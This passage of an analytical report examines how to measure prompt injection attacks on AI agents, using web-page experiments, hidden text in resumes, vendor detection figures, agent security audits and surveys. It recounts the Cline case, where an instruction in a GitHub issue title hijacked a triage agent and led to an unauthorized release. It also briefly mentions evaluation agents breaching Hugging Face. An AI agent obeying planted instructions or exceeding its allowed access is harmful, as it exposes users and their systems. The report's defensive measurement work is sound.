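To see whether such text works, Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 0.6% for closed models and 4.2% for small open ones. About 13% of runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model, so some injections failed without the model resisting them. Models followed the injection 3.9% of the time when they received plain text and 0.2% when they received the raw response from the website, which preserves signs that the text was hidden. Developers who strip formatting to save tokens may therefore be making injections more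 effective.

These models had no tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a hijacked agent would do. However, Chen and colleagues also found low rates, with unrevised injections from live websites succeeding on at most 4% of tasks.

Every scan of this kind gives a minimum count of injections. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages, and a site can hide its injection from visitors it doesn't recognize as AI agents, so the scans are best at finding careless attackers.

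### Resumes, messages and prompts

Job applicants also have a motive to plant text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from the recruiting company hireEZ for text that people can't see, such as white letters on a white background. Its detector flagged 2,030 resumes, about 1%.

Of the 1% of resumes counted, more than 90% contained only hidden keywords or invented experience, with no instruction to a model. Under the narrower definition, which requires an instruction, the count drops to about 140, or one resume in 1,400. Applicants were already hiding keywords to fool keyword searches in 2019, before employers commonly screened resumes with language models.

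Zhang and colleagues call 1% a conservative minimum, but their hand checks suggest that the true rate could be lower or higher. They estimate that 14% of the detector's alarms were false. They found no hidden text in 100 of the resumes that their detectors had passed, but a sample of 100 could miss it even if 2% or 3% of the passed resumes contained it, which would be more than the rate they reported.

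The trend in flagged resumes is more informative than the level. In one of the two datasets, the flagged share (*a* in the harm formula) fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The estimated monthly number of flagged resumes (*N* × *a*) still rose, because people sent in more resumes.

There is less evidence of attacks through messages. Check Point Research (2026), part of a company that sells security products, noted in a May bulletin that researchers had identified phishing campaigns that use indirect prompt injection.

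The fastest reported growth comes from the same company. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose roughly fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* headlines this as a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections, but the company inferred that from payload length. It reasons that long payloads are more typical of attacks hidden in content, which is plausible, but a user attempting a jailbreak can also paste in a long text.

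### What makes detections rise

The number of alarms depends on more than the number of attacks. Suppose a security product scans *n* prompts, of which a share *a* contain an attack. If it catches a share *d* of the attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless prompts, the number of alarms is

*n* × (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

A fivefold rise can come from a small change in attackers' behavior. In this invented example there are no false alarms.

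| | March | May | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts scanned | 10 million | 20 million | 2 |
| Share with an attack | 0.1% | 0.125% | 1.25 |
| Share of attacks caught | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Alarms | 4,000 | 20,000 | 5 |

The company gained customers and improved its detector, and the share of prompts with an attack rose by only a quarter. Reporting alarms as a share of prompts, as Check Point did for May, corrects for changes in traffic but not for a better detector or for new customers who face more attacks than the old ones.

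False alarms can also make up most of the count when attacks are rare. If 1,000 of a million prompts contain an attack, a detector that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other prompts will raise 900 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones.

In the resume study, the number of resumes flagged depended heavily on the detector. Zhang and colleagues ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which were known to contain hidden text. Their published accuracy figures imply that PromptGuard flagged about 11 resumes, PromptArmor about 12 and Data Sentinel more than 9,000. A company that switched from PromptGuard to Data Sentinel would record far more attacks even if the actual number stayed the same.

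Check Point could settle the question by running one fixed version of its detector on stored samples from March and May, checking some of the alarms by hand, and publishing the number of prompts scanned. Google's repeated scans of archived web pages are closer to this approach.

### A hijacking that reached users

Public accounts of an outsider hijacking an agent and causing real consequences are rare. One of the clearest involves Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used a Claude-powered agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that people post on the project's GitHub page.

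Anyone can post an issue, and the attacker put an instruction in the title of one. The agent followed it. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, the attacker reportedly combined this with a second weakness, in the stored files that Cline's automated jobs reuse, and obtained credentials for publishing new versions of the tool. On February 17, 2026, someone used a publishing token that was still valid to release an unauthorized version. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who installed or updated Cline.

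LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours. The number of people affected was probably lower than the title suggests, because automated systems also download such packages. Cline withdrew the release and revoked the token the same day. It described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed. Users still got software they hadn't asked for, with full access to their machines, and the attacker could have sent something worse the same way.

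Slow repairs can leave time for an attack. According to the newsletter post *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), security researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on February 9 after getting no response to his reports. The unauthorized release came eight days later, whereas the published repairs of hosted assistants took a median of about four months.

Cline's case is also hard to classify because the attack began with an injection and ended in the software supply chain, meaning the packages, connectors and marketplaces that agents depend on. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) write in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* that confirmed incidents cluster in the supply chain, while attacks that run from an injection to a harmful action are still mostly laboratory demonstrations. A database that allows one cause per incident would count the Cline attack in only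 one of these two categories.

News coverage often fails to distinguish incidents from demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes demonstrations by four research teams that broke agents in ten days in July. VentureBeat wrote that a weakness in Claude Cowork had "played out in production", but researchers at the security firm PromptArmor stole the files while testing the product. Incidents with no outside attacker, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's evaluation agents, need a separate count because defenses against planted instructions wouldn't have prevented them.

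### Why so few hijackings are on record

A victim may never notice an attack, because a hijacked agent often finishes the user's task too. The logs may not reveal the attack either. Neelou and colleagues point out that many agents act under their user's login, so when an agent sends a file, the log lists the user as the sender whether the user or an attacker asked for it. Agents with their own accounts at least leave a separate trail.

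Companies that notice a hijacked agent generally have no duty to report it as such. If the attacker took personal data, the company may have to report the loss, but the incident can end up in the statistics as an ordinary data breach. The attack on Cline became known because almost everything about it was public, including the issue, the package and the earlier warning. An attacker who forwards a few emails from a private inbox leaves nothing for outsiders to find. The record therefore probably overrepresents attacks on open software relative to attacks on office assistants.

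Even a complete list of incidents would need a denominator, such as the number of agent runs. Suppose a database lists three hijackings in one year and 12 in the next, while the number of agent runs grows tenfold. The recorded rate per run has fallen by 60%. If victims have also become twice as likely to notice and report a hijacking, the true number of hijackings has only doubled, and the true rate per run has fallen by 80%.

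Vendors could supply much better figures if each searched a random sample of its agents' runs for planted instructions and recorded how many the agents followed. That would give *a* and a real-world success rate from the same data. Perplexity already has some of the data needed in the pages behind BrowseSafe++.

### Scoring a hundred agents

Audits examine the agents themselves, so the shortage of incidents doesn't limit them. For the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), published in June 2026, Neelou and colleagues scored 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to customer-service bots. They based the scores on public evidence and didn't attack the agents.

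Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the method. Each agent gets three scores:

- attack surface (*A*, from 1 to 10), based on ten factors such as the outside content it reads and the tools it runs
- blast radius (*B*, from 1 to 10), the damage a hijacked agent could do
- defense controls (*D*, from 0 to 15), up to three points each for input filters, isolation, limits on actions, output filters and monitoring

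The scores apply to the agent's default settings. A defense can get three points only if public evidence supports it, two if the vendor has documented it in detail, and one if the assessors inferred it from the agent's design. An approval system that users can switch off in one step gets at most one point.

The quadrants come from *A* and *D*, with dividing lines at 5 and 7.

| | Defense below 7 | Defense 7 or higher |
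|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or higher | 40% | 11% |
| Attack surface below 5 | 16% | 33% |

Forty-four percent of the agents reached the defense threshold, although Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* implies that 89% failed. Most of this 44% missed the top group because their attack surface was too small, which isn't a security failing. The threshold is also modest, at less than half of the 15 available points.

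The results are also sensitive to the attack-surface cutoff of 5. Any agent with the lethal trifecta gets at least 4.8, and Neelou and colleagues found the trifecta in 98% of the agents, yet 49% scored below 5. If the assessors applied the rule as written, at least 47 of the 100 agents scored between 4.8 and 5, and a slightly lower cutoff would have moved many of them into the top group. The 44% figure is more robust than the 11% figure.

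A single overall score combines all three dimensions:

*B* × (*A* × *D*/7 + 5) / (*A* + 5)

A higher score is supposed to mean that a company can accept more risk from the agent, but the score rises with blast radius (*B*) even when the agent has no defenses (*D* = 0). With *A* = 6, such an agent scores 0.9 if its blast radius is 2 and 3.6 if its blast radius is 8. Under Adversa AI's reading guide, the first would be "critical risk" and the second only "high risk", although a hijacker could do far more damage with the second. Buyers would do better to look at the three separate scores.

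Neelou told Help Net Security that the 17% of claimed defenses with independent verification are those with evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential documents. That evidence can be published research, code that anyone can inspect, or documented compliance, so the share of defenses that an outsider has actually attacked could be much lower.

Adversa AI leads the project, employs the report's named authors and sells AI security, so it gains if buyers conclude that agents ship without enough protection. Its *Authors & Contributors* describes the project as vendor-neutral, and Help Net Security called it independent. Readers can check the work against the published rules. The most useful advice, which doesn't require buying anything, is Neelou and colleagues' recommendation to isolate agents that run tools, limit their credentials and monitor what the agents send out.

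Later editions will be hard to compare with this one. An agent's attack-surface score goes up when researchers publish a flaw in it, and never goes down for lack of published flaws. If more researchers study agents next year, the average agent will look easier to attack even if nothing about it has changed. Defense scores can also rise just because a vendor publishes better documentation. The trifecta figure, already at 98%, can hardly rise even if agents gain more permissions.

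### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 facts about each drawn from public material. The developers had four weeks to make corrections, but only four responses were substantive. The index has no overall score, so it doesn't depend on weights or thresholds.

Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. They found documented defenses against prompt injection for seven agents, and sandboxes or virtual machines for nine. Only four agents had safety documents of their own. Other agents had only documents about the underlying model, which don't cover the tools, memory and permissions that the developer added.

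Like the AIRQ, the index measures what developers disclose, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a defense is missing. One developer may test an agent thoroughly and publish nothing, while another may document a filter that doesn't work. Neither audit measures how often attacks on these agents would succeed. The team also changed the index's selection rules and questions substantially after the first edition in 2024, which makes it less useful for tracking disclosure over time.

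### What the leading developers publish

In February 2026, VentureBeat compared system cards from three developers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 broke down attack success rates by surface, by number of attempts, and by whether safeguards were on. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without those breakdowns. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates. An earlier OpenAI card, for GPT-5, mentioned more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, which measures the testing effort rather than how well the model resisted attacks.

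By November, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published absolute rates. The table compares Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's study of GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's study of attacking swarms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main divisions | Coding, computer use, browser | Model version, kind of attack | Attacking model, defending model |
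| Attempt budget per scenario | 200 for coding and computer use, 10 for the browser | Main results are averages over attacks | 150 or 320 queries |
| Safeguards outside the model | On and off | Main comparison is between models | Off, with one small test with them on |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies because the tests differ so much. Anthropic's are the most useful for choosing where to use an agent, since they are broken down by surface. Google DeepMind's best show how much the results depend on the attacker.

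Anthropic repeats most of its tests with each major release, but the OpenAI and Google DeepMind figures come from research papers, which the companies need not update for their next models. All the figures in the table come from tests, so customers can't use them to learn how many real users' agents encountered or followed an injection last month.

### Surveys of organizations

In a 2026 survey of 919 organizations by Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and their connections, 88% reported at least one security incident involving an AI agent. That is hard to reconcile with the handful of hijackings on public record unless "incident" covers much more than hijacking, such as an employee's mistake or an agent accessing a file it shouldn't have. Respondents can also report only what they noticed or suspect, so a company that starts monitoring its agents may change its answer from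 "no" to "yes" even as it becomes safer.

More respondents wouldn't solve this. The October 2026 survey by IRONSCALES, an email security company, included 501 professionals. If they were a random sample, any percentage would have a margin of error of about four points, which is good enough for most purposes. But that margin covers only sampling error, not respondents' ignorance of undetected attacks or the sponsor's interest in asking about threats that its products address.

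The same caution applies to surveys of adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. That wording counts a company with one trial account the same as one that runs its customer service on agents. Answers like these can show how worried or interested managers are, and a sponsor could track changes in those attitudes by repeating its questions word for word. To measure security, a survey would have to ask for facts respondents can look up, such as how many agents can send email without approval and when someone last tested them.
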